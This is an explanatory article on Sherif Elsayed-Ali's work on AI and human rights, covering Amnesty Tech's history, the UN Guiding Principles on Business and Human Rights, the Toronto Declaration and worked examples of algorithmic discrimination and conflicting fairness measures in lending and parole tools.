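# Sherif Elsayed-Ali on AI and human rights

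## Who is Sherif Elsayed-Ali, and which human rights ideas does he apply to AI?

Sherif Elsayed-Ali is an engineer and human rights specialist who helped set up Amnesty International's technology programme and its work on artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that governments and companies should govern AI with existing human rights law instead of new ethics principles. He helped shape the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning that Amnesty and the digital rights group Access Now launched on 16 May 2018. He later worked at Element AI, a Canadian AI company, and then co-founded a business that uses AI to cut emissions from cement plants.

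His small published record on AI consists of short essays and interviews, mostly from 2016 to 2020, and the Declaration, which was a collective text. The essays are too short to explain much of the law they rely on, so this section covers the legal background as well as his career.

### Career

Elsayed-Ali studied engineering and international law at the American University in Cairo and took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard Kennedy School, according to his speaker page for RightsCon, a digital rights conference. Computer Says Maybe, a technology podcast that interviewed him, describes him as a civil engineer by training who later did humanitarian and human rights research for the UN and non-profits. At Amnesty he was global head of refugee and migrants' rights and then director of global issues. His public biographies give no dates for these early posts.

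Amnesty moved into technology gradually, according to Baker (2022), whose *The Journey of Amnesty Tech* draws on interviews with the people involved, including Elsayed-Ali. In 2012 Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as a project officer for technology and human rights, its first post of the kind. Most colleagues then saw technology as a communication tool, "a medium at best" in Elsayed-Ali's words. Panic Button, a phone app that let activists in danger alert trusted contacts, helped change their minds. It worked badly, but it gave staff something concrete to discuss. Edward Snowden's leak of documents on mass surveillance in 2013 also helped, by persuading Amnesty's leadership that it needed a dedicated team.

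Even so, the team took about a year and a half to get one and a half posts, with O'Carroll working full time and Elsayed-Ali spending half his time as manager. Another year passed before Amnesty paid for a full-time manager and a researcher. In 2015 the team took in its first technologist, a visiting fellow. Its early work was on surveillance, and it turned to AI later. By mid-2020 the programme, by then called Amnesty Tech, had 15 people in seven countries.

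Elsayed-Ali co-founded Amnesty Tech, although RightsCon and Computer Says Maybe say he "founded" it. He uses "co-founded" himself on the World Economic Forum's page *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, Baker uses it in a case study that Amnesty supported, and the Skoll Foundation describes O'Carroll as a co-founder too. Alix Dunn, an informal adviser to the programme, told Baker that O'Carroll was "the main fire" behind the internal campaign. Elsayed-Ali contributed his seniority. He had been at Amnesty longer and, as he put it, had "a lot of capital in the organisation", which he used to get the proposal for a team approved.

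He went from Amnesty to Element AI, first as director of partnerships and later, according to OpenGlobalRights' author page *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, as director of its AI for Climate work. While there, he also co-chaired a World Economic Forum council on human rights and technology and held a fellowship at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights. He then co-founded and was chief executive of Carbon Re, which applies machine learning to the energy use of cement kilns. He told Edwards (2021), in *Carbon Re*, that the company was formed in October 2020. The University of Cambridge, where some of the research behind it began, dates the founding to 2021 and names Daniel Summerbell, Buffy Price and Aidan O'Sullivan as the other co-founders. His interviews from those years, such as Omaar's *5 Q's for Sherif Elsayed-Ali, Co-founder and CEO of Carbon Re*, are about cement and carbon. He then co-founded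 Nexus Climate, an advisory firm for climate technology.

He is now a senior fellow at the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank that campaigns for market reform and digital sovereignty. The Org's profile *Sherif Elsayed-Ali* has "Senior Fellow" in its heading but "Executive Director" in its text. An April 2026 transcription of the institute's *About Us* lists Cori Crider as executive director and Elsayed-Ali as senior fellow, so "Senior Fellow" should be the correct title.

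### Amnesty's AI initiative in 2017

Amnesty announced its AI and human rights initiative on 7 June 2017, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. In its summary of an interview with Elsayed-Ali, Digital Podcast credits him with establishing the initiative. Amnesty's secretary general, Salil Shetty, made the announcement, and the words are his and the organisation's.

In *Artificial Intelligence for good*, Shetty (2017) described two possible versions of 2037. In one, AI systems control access to healthcare, jobs and mortgages, and a handful of companies and countries collect the gains. In the other, engineers build systems that detect and correct bias in data, people can question and challenge the decisions, and the law makes clear who is responsible for them. He welcomed technologists' interest in ethics but argued that "such ethics must be based on human rights principles". He noted that governments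 already had binding obligations and that companies already had a responsibility to respect rights.

The initiative was mostly a plan at that stage. Amnesty meant to centre it on a set of human rights principles for AI, developed through events with rights groups around the world. New research would begin with the use of AI in policing. Amnesty was already campaigning for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and looking for ways to use AI in human rights work. Soon after the summit, Anna Bacciarelli, who worked in the technology programme, described the intended principles as design and policy recommendations that would be practical enough for the people who build and deploy AI systems. She said the principles would have to address bias in historic data, systems that nobody can examine, unclear responsibility when something goes wrong, and the narrow range of people who build the software.

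### What human rights law binds states to do

Human rights law is the body of treaties and standards that grew out of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Declaration is not a treaty, but two covenants that came into force in 1976 made most of its contents binding on the states that ratify them. One covers civil and political rights, and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights. According to the United Nations, every member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80 percent have ratified four or more.

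A state that ratifies a human rights treaty must respect, protect and fulfil the rights in it. Respecting them means not interfering with them. Protecting them means guarding people against abuses, including those by private parties such as companies. Fulfilling them means taking positive steps so that people can enjoy them in practice. Those rights are enforced first through national law and courts. If those fail, a person may be able to complain to a regional or international body.

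The same is true when governments use software. If an agency uses a program to decide who receives disability support, and the program wrongly cuts people off, the agency has interfered with their rights just as a careless official would have. Bacciarelli described a similar case, in which the American Civil Liberties Union took Idaho to court on behalf of 4,000 people with intellectual or developmental disabilities after the state cut their publicly funded healthcare without explaining why. The group's data scientists found that the software behind the cuts relied on flawed and unrepresentative data.

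Equality is the part of human rights law most often relevant to such programs. Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the second covenant, defined both in a 2009 general comment. Direct discrimination means treating one person worse than another in a similar situation on a prohibited ground such as ethnicity or political opinion, as when an employer rejects applicants because of their politics. Indirect discrimination arises from a law, policy or practice that looks neutral but disproportionately affects a protected group. The committee gives the example of a school that requires a birth certificate for enrolment, when ethnic minorities and non-nationals are more likely to lack one.

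Indirect discrimination requires no hostile intent, which is important for software because it has no intentions to examine. The committee also extended the state's duty to the private sector. It named credit providers among those who may "directly or indirectly deny access to housing or mortgages" on prohibited grounds, and told states to adopt measures, including legislation, to prevent this.

### How past bias passes into a machine learning system

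Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but machine learning software derives its rules from example data. A hypothetical bank shows how this works and where it goes wrong.

The bank has 10,000 old loan applications. Each file records the applicant's income, debts and postcode, and whether staff approved or refused the loan. A simple program gives each piece of information a numerical weight, arbitrary at first, and adds the weighted items into a score. It compares the score with the decision in the file and, if they differ, shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. In this process, called training, the program goes through the files many times, until its scores reproduce most of the old decisions. The bank then tests the program on files it had held back and, if the scores match those decisions too, uses it to score new applicants.

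Now suppose the old decisions were unfair. Among applicants with the same income, debts and likelihood of repaying, staff approved 80 in every 100 from the north of the city but only 50 in every 100 from the south, where most of an ethnic minority lives. The weights that best reproduce those decisions will include a penalty for a southern postcode. Two new applicants with identical finances will then get different scores if one lives in the north and the other in the south. Testing the program on the held-back files won't reveal the problem, because those files contain the same unfair refusals and the program passes by reproducing them.

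Removing ethnicity from the data would not help, because the data never included it. The postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity, as many other details could in a real bank. The staff who refused southerners because of their ethnicity discriminated directly. The program applies one formula to everybody, so its results fit the committee's description of indirect discrimination more closely, although a lawyer might argue that using a postcode that tracks ethnicity almost perfectly is also direct discrimination. The law allows differences between groups that have a reasonable and objective justification, so a bank may refuse people who probably cannot repay. This bank has no such defence, because its staff refused people based on ethnicity, not risk.

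The bank could do better by training the program on repayment instead of past approvals, but it only has repayment records for people it lent to. It has lent to fewer southerners, so the program's estimates for them will tend to be less reliable.

Bacciarelli cited a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica as showing that biased algorithms recommended longer parole sentences for black inmates in Florida. But the reporters had examined scores that predicted reoffending among people arrested in one Florida county, and the software's maker disputed their analysis. Her general point, that a system trained on a biased record can reproduce that bias, does not depend on this example.

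### What companies owe, and to whom

Human rights treaties bind states, but most commercial AI comes from companies. The standard answer to this problem is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011. Their three parts cover the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and the victim's access to remedy.

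The first part restates states' existing obligations. A state is not automatically responsible for abuses by a private company, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress them. It keeps those obligations when it contracts out a public service. For example, a ministry that hires a firm to run its benefits software still has to oversee the firm.

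Under the second part, companies of every size and sector should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm they are involved in, whether or not the local government is willing to enforce its own laws. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, because the text creates no new obligations in international law and legal liability remains largely a matter for national law. When Elsayed-Ali or Amnesty writes that companies have human rights duties, they are relying on an expected standard of conduct that has wide official backing but that a court will not necessarily enforce.

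How much a company must do depends on how close it is to the harm. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes to it should end its contribution and use whatever influence it has over the others involved. A company whose only connection is that a business partner did harm linked to its products or services should still use its influence, and should consider ending the relationship if it has none, but it need not provide the remedy itself. These distinctions suit AI, where one company may build a model and another use it. The bank in the example causes the harm. The supplier that sold it the program might be contributing to the harm or only linked to it, and the two companies could disagree about which.

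Companies are supposed to find such problems through human rights due diligence, which has four steps. The company first assesses how its activities affect or could affect people's rights, with advice from experts and from the people who may be affected. It then acts on the findings by giving a named part of the business the responsibility, budget and authority to make changes. Next, it tracks whether the response is working, using figures and feedback from the people concerned. Finally, it reports publicly on what it has done, and this report should be formal if the risk of severe harm is high.

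Before launch, the bank would start by comparing approval rates between groups, among applicants with similar finances, and talking to residents of the southern districts. Acting on the result could mean retraining the program or abandoning it. The bank would then have to keep checking, because applicants and lending conditions change, and due diligence is meant to continue for as long as the activity does. A lender normally considers how a bad model could harm its own business, but due diligence requires it to consider harm to applicants too. Due diligence may help the bank in court, but under the United Nations text, companies should not assume that it will clear them of liability.

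The third part of the Guiding Principles covers what happens when prevention fails. States must ensure that victims have an effective remedy, meaning a real way to challenge the decision and have the harm put right. This may be an apology, compensation, a fine or a court order to stop. Companies should run their own complaint procedures, which people can use without going to court first. The text also describes the obstacles to getting a remedy: cost, the difficulty of finding a lawyer, and the company's usual advantage in money and information over the person complaining.

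Machine learning makes that last obstacle worse. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal, not the city's approval rates, and cannot know that a neighbour across the river with the same salary got the loan. The bank may not be able to explain the refusal either. An auditor could read the weights in the simple program above, but Bacciarelli was writing about deep learning, in which the calculation passes through many layers. She reported that even the developers could not say how such a system had reached a given decision, and asked whether anyone should use such systems for critical decisions at all.

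## Why does he want AI governed by human rights rather than by ethics principles?

Elsayed-Ali made his case in two short essays in 2018, when companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing many sets of AI ethics principles (voluntary statements of values). He found the interest in ethics encouraging, but complained that people in the debate usually gave human rights "nothing more than a passing reference".

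He certainly wrote the later essay, *New human rights principles on artificial intelligence*, which OpenGlobalRights published on 15 August 2018 and openDemocracy reprinted under his byline as *Human rights and artificial intelligence*. He probably also wrote the April essay, the World Economic Forum's *Why embracing human rights will ensure AI works for all*, because its argument is so similar. But that essay circulates without a byline, and the Forum's author page for him lists no articles, so points that appear only there are probably, but not certainly, his.

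### The argument

Put together, the two essays give this argument:

1. AI systems already help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, so people need protection from their errors and biases.
2. The technology crosses borders, so the protection people get from it should not depend on where they live.
3. Ethics that vary by culture would give people different levels of protection.
4. Human rights are the only internationally agreed framework protecting freedom, justice, dignity and equality, and they have seven decades of practice behind them.
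5. People who write AI ethics should therefore build them on human rights.

The April essay describes human rights as "the core around which AI ethics are defined and developed". This is milder than replacing ethics with human rights, since it leaves ethicists plenty to do, but it rules out an ethics that starts from scratch.

The point about culture counts only against ethical codes that vary from place to place, not against a code written for the whole world. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about agreement, which is that states have negotiated and ratified human rights treaties, whereas anybody can write a universal code. *Human rights and AI*, a page on the Toronto Declaration's website, makes the same case on behalf of the whole group: an ethical approach is necessary, but ethical principles are not universal, so governance must start with existing law. Philip Alston,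 a human rights lawyer and former UN expert, said more bluntly that "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours", a remark quoted in a 2023 study of AI governance and human rights by Chatham House, a London policy institute.

The same study supports his complaint about passing references to human rights. Chatham House found that many sets of AI principles don't mention human rights, and that only about 15 percent of those that do use them as a framework. It says this is partly because software developers generally don't invite human rights specialists to discussions of responsible AI, and governments may bring in human rights lawyers late or not at all.

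Elsayed-Ali says little in his essays about enforcement, which other advocates treat as the main reason to prefer rights. *Governance with teeth* (2019), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes this argument most fully. After Google's employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to improve drone targeting for the US military, the company published AI principles and promised not to build certain technologies, but it did not disclose how far the principles affected its work. Facebook joined the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that develops good practice, and funded an ethics institute in Munich, while researchers found that its system for delivering adverts discriminated by race and gender. ARTICLE 19 also cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, who told software engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics and found that this had no "observed effect"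 on their work.

These examples show that ethical commitments can be empty, but not that human rights commitments work better, since McNamara's team did not test a human rights text on another group of engineers. The Facebook case helps the argument a little, because the company also faced a charge of housing discrimination, which has consequences that membership of a partnership does not. But that charge came under American domestic law, which would have applied regardless of international human rights.

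### What he thinks companies owe

In January 2016, more than a year before Amnesty announced its AI initiative, Elsayed-Ali told Singularity Hub, a technology news site, that technology companies should resist abusive requests from governments and ask at the outset how somebody could misuse a product.

Both pieces of advice follow from the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company should respect rights even where the local government does not. Google's Project Dragonfly, for example, was a search engine for China that would have hidden results the Chinese government considered politically sensitive. ARTICLE 19 judged that this would violate international standards on free expression and Google's own AI principles. A company that followed Elsayed-Ali's advice would have asked about censorship before engineers started work, and then had to decide whether it could enter the market.

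*How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* (World Economic Forum, 2018) gave a more detailed list of what companies should do. The Forum published it on 13 March as the work of its Global Future Council on Human Rights, whose co-chair was Erica Kochi of UNICEF Innovation. Elsayed-Ali later co-chaired a Forum council on human rights and technology, but the evidence suggests he did not write the paper. The Forum's announcement does not name him, his RightsCon biography does not mention the paper, and the April essay, which he may have written, attributes the recommendations to "a few people" and calls them "their thoughts".

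The April essay discusses four recommendations. Inclusion means developers should consider everyone a system will affect. A diagnostic tool, for instance, has to allow for differences between populations and age groups, and a more diverse team is more likely to build one that does. The Forum's announcement gives the example of a lending algorithm trained mostly on data from cities, which could unfairly exclude rural applicants, who have less digital infrastructure and so leave fewer records.

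Fairness concerns the training data. The essay mentions the over-policing of minority groups, which distorts crime data because police record more offences where they patrol more. A program trained on those records would rate the same districts as dangerous, and sending more patrols there would produce still more records. The essay proposes correcting the data and designing the algorithm to counter the bias. According to Sinha, in *How To Make Machine Learning More Human*, the white paper also recommended giving fairness priority in a system's evaluation metrics, so that a team could not call a model successful on accuracy alone.

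Explanation means that people should know when AI is making or aiding a decision and be able to learn the reasons for it. The April essay's example is the software that US courts and correction departments use for bail, sentencing and parole. Officials often don't know how it works because another organisation developed it and keeps the details private. Bacciarelli described a different problem in deep learning, where even the developers may not be able to explain a result. A court can solve the problem of secrecy by refusing to buy software it cannot inspect, but disclosure does much less to explain deep learning results.

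An example from the white paper, which Sinha retells, shows why somebody needs to be able to check the reasoning. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used machine learning to find pneumonia patients who could safely go home. The model recommended sending home patients with asthma because few of them had developed complications in the past. Doctors knew this was because they routinely put such patients in intensive care. The pattern in the data was real, but following the recommendation would have removed the treatment that produced it.

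The last recommendation, on remedy, is that people should keep the right to challenge an automated decision through a clear appeal procedure, and that developers should keep testing their systems for discriminatory trends. The white paper put more of this burden on developers than the essay does. In Sinha's account, it made them responsible for the use and actions of their systems and for providing visible ways to seek redress.

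The white paper starts from the view that most governments could not yet regulate machine learning well, so companies had to govern themselves more actively. Its four principles for companies are therefore voluntary, which is awkward for anyone who prefers human rights because ethics principles are voluntary. The four principles differ from most ethics codes by including a procedure. In extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report outlines recommendations on integrating human rights into machine learning*, the white paper asks companies to build non-discrimination into their human rights due diligence and to be open about what they find and do. Outsiders can at least ask to see the results, which is more than most ethics codes offered in 2018, although a company could still refuse.

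### Vague wording and conflicting rights

Engineers may object that "non-discrimination" is too general to build anything from. Suppose the bank in the earlier example finds a program that predicts repayment perfectly. Of every 100 applicants in each region, 90 would repay in the north and 70 in the south, because southern wages are lower. If the bank lends only to those who would repay, it approves 90 northerners and 70 southerners. To equalize the approval rates, it must refuse 20 northerners who would have repaid, lend to 20 southerners who won't, or do some of each. The test in human rights law is whether the gap has a reasonable and objective justification, which doesn't give the programmer a number to work with.

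Chatham House considers the charge that human rights are vague "largely unfounded". Courts and UN bodies have spent decades applying general wording to particular cases, and a company can consult that record, whereas no court has ever had to decide what "beneficence" in an ethics code requires. This is a good reply to someone who thinks ethics principles are clearer, but a weaker one to an engineer with a deadline. In the same study, Chatham House accepts that courts may have to pay more attention to statistical method and adopt "more standardized thresholds where possible", which suggests that the thresholds engineers want are often missing.

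Elsayed-Ali conceded much of this himself. In August 2018 he wrote that the Toronto Declaration would need practical guidelines for engineers and product managers before it was effective, and that Amnesty was starting to work on them. Others have tried to close the gap through design. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) proposes taking the four values behind the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity) as top-level requirements that guide the whole design of a system. The method looks workable, but a team could use it just as easily with an ethics code. It also starts from a European charter, so it gives up some of the worldwide agreement that was supposed to be the advantage of human rights.

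Rights also conflict. Police who scan the faces of a crowd may protect some people's safety but intrude on everybody's privacy and deter some from attending. Human rights lawyers have a better answer here, because they have a settled method for such cases. Chatham House illustrates it with the right of peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee first considers whether a government has interfered with the right. If so, it considers whether the interference was lawful, and whether it was necessary and proportionate to a purpose the covenant allows, such as public safety.

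This method would probably count against a system that stores the face of every person at a protest march indefinitely. Police who searched the march for one dangerous suspect and deleted all the other images at once would have a much stronger defence. The study similarly concludes that human rights law does not require a ban on facial recognition in general if a system has proper limits and a good safety reason, even though many campaigners speak as if it did. A few rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, allow no balancing.

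ARTICLE 19 found that ethics principles seldom include guidance on what to do when two of them conflict, so human rights law's method for resolving conflicts is a real difference. But the method is limited because it was developed to judge governments, which must point to a law and a public purpose. When a company weighs an applicant's right to an explanation against its own trade secrets, it is judging its own case and may never have to defend the result before anyone independent.

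### Companies, borders and how far states agree

The legal objection is that human rights treaties bind states, not companies. The usual reply is to cite the UN Guiding Principles. Chatham House adds that national laws, investors and public pressure increasingly give companies reasons to take their responsibility seriously. It thought a proposed EU directive on compulsory due diligence would be "transformative". The EU adopted the directive in 2024, but its legislators agreed in December 2025 to confine it to the very largest companies.

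This objection is more serious than it first appears because of Elsayed-Ali's point about borders. A state owes its treaty duties mainly to people in its territory or jurisdiction. If a company in California sells a flawed hiring program to an employer in Kenya, a rejected Kenyan applicant can seek protection from Kenya but will struggle to hold the United States responsible. The corporate responsibility to respect rights does follow the product across borders, since it covers everyone a company's operations affect, but it is the part of the framework that courts are least likely to enforce.

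Another argument is that human rights already have worldwide agreement. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI (2022)* responds to some critics' description of human rights as a Western idea by noting that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India. Chatham House adds that every state is party to at least some of the core human rights treaties and that every UN member takes part in reviews of its record. It doubts that governments could agree on AI ethics any more easily than they agreed on human rights in the 1940s, and thinks current geopolitics would probably prevent a new agreement.

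The agreement still has large gaps, two of them in the countries that lead in AI. The United States has not ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights. Both have ratified the convention against racial discrimination, so their shared commitments are strongest on discrimination, the subject that Elsayed-Ali and his colleagues chose for the Toronto Declaration. A worldwide rule on AI and free expression, or on AI and social security, would be much harder to base on commitments that both countries share.

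Human rights law also lets protection vary, because governments have some discretion over how they implement many rights. European lawyers call this discretion the margin of appreciation. A European state, for example, has little room to ban protest generally but more room to decide how to treat protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life. Human rights therefore differ from culturally dependent ethics in degree. They allow differences only above a minimum, which an ethics that depends entirely on culture need not have.

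Elsayed-Ali described human rights as "the only internationally agreed" framework. In 2021, UNESCO's member states also agreed on a text about AI ethics, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It lists respect for human rights as its first value, which is roughly the approach he had recommended.

### Do AI companies accept the responsibility?

Microsoft, Google and Meta have all published human rights policies that commit them to the UN Guiding Principles, but their conduct in 2025 was more mixed.

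In 2019, ARTICLE 19 complained that Google's AI principles had "no teeth". In February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue from the principles. The list had included weapons and any technology whose purpose contravened human rights. The revised principles still mention human rights, as something the company's oversight and due diligence should align with. Supporters of Elsayed-Ali's view could take the deletion as proof that voluntary pledges are worth little, but one of the deleted pledges was itself about human rights, and that did not stop Google from deleting it.

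Microsoft, by contrast, cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a mass scale, and Microsoft's review found evidence supporting parts of the report. The decision was close to what Elsayed-Ali had asked for in 2016, that companies refuse to assist governments' abuses. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the use, and its president, Brad Smith, justified the decision by the company's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

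The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts that promotes the Guiding Principles, focused its June 2025 report to the Human Rights Council on governments and businesses that buy and deploy AI. It found that states were moving from voluntary guidelines towards binding law, but that the rules were still fragmented and had broad exceptions. The report is better evidence about regulation than about the companies that develop the most advanced models. Its findings still matter to those companies, because a customer with firm legal duties has a reason to demand information from its supplier.

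Political pressure on the companies may have weakened in the same period. In *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, ARTICLE 19 accused participants in the February 2025 AI summit in Paris of paying "lip service" to human rights while moving towards deregulation. That is a campaign group's judgement of one event, but it is consistent with the narrowing of the EU directive later that year.

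Some academics now want a new legal instrument. In *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) called for a comprehensive framework under international law. In December 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) published an expert comment in favour of an international AI bill of human rights, partly because it could reduce legal uncertainty about what AI companies and regulators must do. In his 2018 essays, Elsayed-Ali wanted companies to apply existing standards and did not call for a new instrument.

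## What does the Toronto Declaration require, and what came of it?

The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, has 59 numbered paragraphs and creates no new law. It sets out what the existing duties of states and companies mean for anyone who builds, buys or uses machine learning. Only the treaties behind the text are binding, so Access Now (2018) overstated the declaration's status when its launch release called it a global ethics framework "that is legally binding".

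### How the group wrote it

Elsayed-Ali recalled in his openDemocracy essay that the declaration was drafted after interviews and discussions with dozens of experts in AI, human rights and business. The group focused on discrimination because real cases were already building up.

*Authors*, a page on the Declaration's website by Amnesty International and Access Now, lists five lead drafters: Anna Bacciarelli and Joe Westby of Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvégi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick of Access Now. They wrote the original document and oversaw the later editing. Elsayed-Ali was on the seven-member steering committee, which helped decide the Declaration's scope, content and purpose. He also attended the drafting day, but nothing in the public record attributes a particular paragraph to him.

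That meeting took place on 15 May 2018 at the Toronto offices of Element AI, the company he later joined. The credits list 32 people, who discussed the main points and edited sections together. They included a policy manager from Facebook, Element AI's head of research, a researcher from Canada's foreign ministry and an officer from the UN human rights office. Amnesty and Access Now launched the Declaration the next day at the opening of RightsCon.

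The Toronto Declaration's wording changed after its launch. The launch-day preamble, in Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018), gave "the public and the private sector" a shared set of obligations and responsibilities under human rights law. The current paragraph 14 gives obligations to governments and responsibilities to companies, which states the law more accurately.

### An invented reoffending tool

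Suppose a parole board wants to buy a program that predicts which prisoners will commit another crime if released. The program and its figures are invented. The seller tests the program on the records of 2,000 people who left prison some years ago, 1,000 from each of two ethnic groups, and compares its predictions with what those people did after release.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
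| People in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as likely to reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and did reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the program caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flagged | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

The company can truthfully advertise that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would stay out of trouble are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

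### What the parole board would have to do

Paragraphs 22 to 41 cover states. Under paragraph 31, the board must investigate the program for discrimination before buying it where possible, before using it, and for as long as it keeps it. The declaration requires the investigation but only suggests methods, which follow the words "This may include": impact assessments, trials before release, live audits, independent expert review and disclosure of known limitations. Another suggested method, which is unusually demanding, would give people from affected groups "decision-making power" in the design, testing and review. For the parole tool, that could mean giving former prisoners a vote on whether the board buys it.

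These tests would reveal the gap between 20 and 5 percent only if somebody had recorded the prisoners' ethnicity. Paragraph 19 acknowledges that collecting such data is difficult for some groups and calls for extra protection of sensitive data. E. Tendayi Achiume, then the United Nations special rapporteur on racism, went further in a June 2020 report, urging states to publish statistics broken down by race or ethnicity and criticising some EU countries for prohibiting the collection of this data.

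Under paragraph 32, the board should tell the public that it uses the program, explain in plain terms how the program reaches its results, and choose a program that outsiders can audit. States should not use "black box" systems at all in high-risk contexts. Parole is surely such a context, so a deep learning program that nobody could explain would fail this test however accurate it was, while a simple points score might pass.

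Paragraph 33 also requires training for officials and independent oversight, by judges where necessary. Under paragraphs 34 and 35, the board must keep control of how staff use the program and make the company carry out human rights due diligence. The duty to promote equality, in paragraphs 36 and 37, involves bringing a wider range of people into science and technology and paying for research on preventing harm. These measures take longer to have an effect, so they would do little for anyone with a parole hearing soon.

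### What the company would have to do

Paragraphs 42 to 51 of the declaration reduce the four due diligence steps in the UN Guiding Principles to three by treating action and the tracking of its results as one step. A company starts by mapping risks, including indirect discrimination and biased or unrepresentative training data, and should consult affected groups and independent experts as it does so.

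Next, the company must act on what it finds. Paragraph 47 requires it to correct for discrimination in the model and the choice of data, to seek diversity in its development team, and to submit the system to outside auditors if there is a significant risk of human rights abuses. A program that helps decide who stays in prison carries such a risk. Under paragraph 48, the company must not deploy the program for parole if it cannot reduce the danger enough. If it does deploy the program, it must keep checking the results.

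The last step is disclosure, in which the company should publish the risks it found and what it did about them. Elsayed-Ali's summary also includes publishing technical specifications, samples of the training data and the sources of the data. In paragraph 51, disclosure "may include" these, so a company could leave them out and still argue that it had complied. For this program, samples of the training data would be people's criminal records, so the company would need to remove anything that identified those people or publish a detailed description instead.

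### What a wrongly flagged prisoner could do

Paragraphs 52 to 56 of the Toronto Declaration require prompt and effective remedies. Companies should set up visible, independent complaint procedures and make particular staff responsible for them. States should make clear who is legally responsible for a decision and provide reparation, which can include compensation, sanctions and guarantees that the harm will not happen again.

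A prisoner would still struggle to use these rights. The 100 mistakes in the first group were discovered because those people had already left prison and committed no further crime. Once the board relies on the program to refuse parole, a prisoner with a wrong flag stays in prison and never gets the chance to disprove it. He can challenge the procedure, or argue that the program treats his group unfairly, but he needs the board's and the company's figures to do either. Paragraph 51 would help by having the company tell people when discrimination has occurred and how to contest the result, but only if somebody first decides that it has occurred.

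### Which disparity counts as discrimination?

Paragraph 13 of the declaration uses the UN Human Rights Committee's definition, under which a distinction based on race or a similar ground is discrimination if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The prisoner's lawyer would point to the effect on innocent people, 20 percent of whom are flagged in one group and 5 percent in the other. The board's lawyer would reply that flagged people in both groups have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, and that ignoring the flag would mean treating equal risks differently. The declaration's 59 paragraphs do not settle the argument, because they do not mention error rates or any other measure of fairness.

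Nor could the company satisfy both lawyers by improving the program a little. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that these measures conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* the share of reoffenders the program catches. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then:

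*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

The formula follows from counting people. The program correctly flags *p* × *c* of the group. If 80 percent of flags are right, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones, which gives the middle term, 0.25. Dividing by 1 − *p* turns the wrong flags into a share of the people who did not reoffend. This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent, for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 percent, for the second. Because *p* differs between the groups, their rates of wrongful flags must also differ if *v* and *c* are equal.

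The company could make the two groups' figures equal. To lower the first group's figure to 5 percent while keeping 80 percent of its flags correct, it could flag only 125 people in that group, and it would catch 100 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 400. It could instead raise the second group's figure to 20 percent by wrongly flagging another 120 of its members, but that would help no one.

The drafters probably knew about the problem. The Toronto Declaration cites ProPublica's investigation of reoffending scores in Florida in paragraph 56, which warns about courts. ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received high scores. The software's maker answered that the scores were equally reliable for both groups. Solon Barocas and William Isaac, who sat on the steering committee with Elsayed-Ali, had both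 published research on bias in such systems.

There is a reasonable case for not naming a single measure, since the Toronto Declaration covers everything from parole to medical diagnosis and the worst kind of mistake differs between them. Paragraph 45 makes roughly this point when it leaves the response to context. But the Declaration also omits the test that human rights lawyers would apply, which is whether a difference has a reasonable and objective justification. Without that test, its standards conflict. Paragraph 29 requires states to "refrain altogether" from using tools that lead to discriminatory outcomes. If every unequal error rate counts as discriminatory, that prohibits almost any imperfect prediction about groups whose recorded rates differ. Paragraph 57, in the conclusion, calls only for avoiding discrimination "where possible".

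The Declaration is more useful on where the 500 and the 200 came from. Paragraph 31 suggests checking a system's "markers of success" for bias and self-fulfilling feedback. The test counted people as reoffenders if the police caught them, and the police may watch one group more closely. If 500 people in each group committed new crimes, but the police caught all of them in the first group and only 200 in the second, the company's table would look the same. Achiume described this as a real problem with American risk tools, quoting research that found their data more predictive of disadvantage and police presence than of a person's behaviour. A board that followed paragraph 31 would have reason to distrust the 80 percent figures, but it would still have to decide for itself how large a gap to tolerate.

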